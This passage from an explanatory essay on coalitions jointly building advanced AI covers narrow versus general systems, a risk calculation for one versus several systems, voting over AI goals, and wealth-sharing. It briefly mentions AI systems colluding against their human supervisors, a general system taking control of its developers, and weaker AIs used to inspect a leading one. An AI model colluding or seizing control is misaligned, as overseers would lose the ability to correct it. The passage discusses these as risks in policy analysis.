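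MAGIC's version of this plan is more cautious. It would first build narrow systems for particular problems, such as curing a disease, and move on to general systems only if it judged them safe enough. A tool that designs drugs might also design poisons, but it is much less likely than a general system to take control of its developers. If narrow tools could provide most of the benefits the members want, the members would have less reason to build a superintelligence.

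### One joint system or several compatible ones

Members who share one organisation could still build several AIs, each supervised by a different member. The AIs would all follow the same safety rules and could work together. The members could share data centres and safety research but train the models separately.

Whether building two systems is safer than building one depends on how much damage a single bad system can do. Suppose each system has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, so a single joint system carries a 10% risk. If the members build two and either could cause a disaster by itself, the risk rises to 19%. If each can stop the other, so that disaster follows only if both are misaligned, the risk falls to 1%. If the two systems share every flaw, the risk is 10% in both cases.

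Separate systems therefore make sense if defence is easier than attack and the members use different data and methods. They also make it harder for one person to take over everything through a hidden loyalty. But they create more sets of weights to steal, and the teams may start racing each other. The systems might also make a deal with each other against their human supervisors, as they do in the story about Consensus-1.

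As a compromise, the coalition could build one leading system and several weaker ones that other members control and use only to inspect the leading one. This would keep some independent judgment without creating several superintelligences. It would work only while the weaker systems could still understand what the stronger one was doing.

### Agree on what the AI should want

Members who build a joint system have to agree on its goals, and voting may not produce agreement. Suppose three members with equal votes are choosing between an AI that follows each country's laws, one that maximises human welfare and one that changes as little as possible. The first member prefers them in that order. The second prefers welfare, then little change, then laws. The third prefers little change, then laws, then welfare. Two members prefer laws to welfare, two prefer welfare to little change, and two prefer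 little change to laws, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner. A two-thirds rule that counted abstentions as refusals might approve none of the options, which could leave the developers' own choice in place by default.

Members could more easily agree on what an AI must never do. Forethought proposes that they vote on constraints, such as a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single person or country. Governments that disagree about religion or economics could still accept such a rule, because each fears that the AI might serve somebody else. Within these shared limits, each country could apply its own laws to the AI used on its territory.

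Constraints don't determine what a superintelligence should do with powers nobody has had before, though. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested building an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He hoped this would give people less reason to fight over whose values went into it. But nobody knows how to specify such a goal precisely, and the members would still have to decide whose wishes counted and how to combine them when people disagreed.

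The members may find it easier to compromise if success would make everyone extremely rich. Suppose a superintelligence would make its owners a million times wealthier, which is about 20 doublings. Half of that wealth is still about 19 doublings. A government that values every doubling equally would value a guaranteed half at 19 doublings, but an even chance of getting everything or gaining nothing at only 10.

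This calculation applies to wealth but not to power. Bostrom notes that many people and governments also care about their position relative to others. A government that wants to be stronger than its rival gains nothing if both become a million times richer. Members should therefore agree on military uses separately from the profits, before they start, while none of them knows who would gain most.
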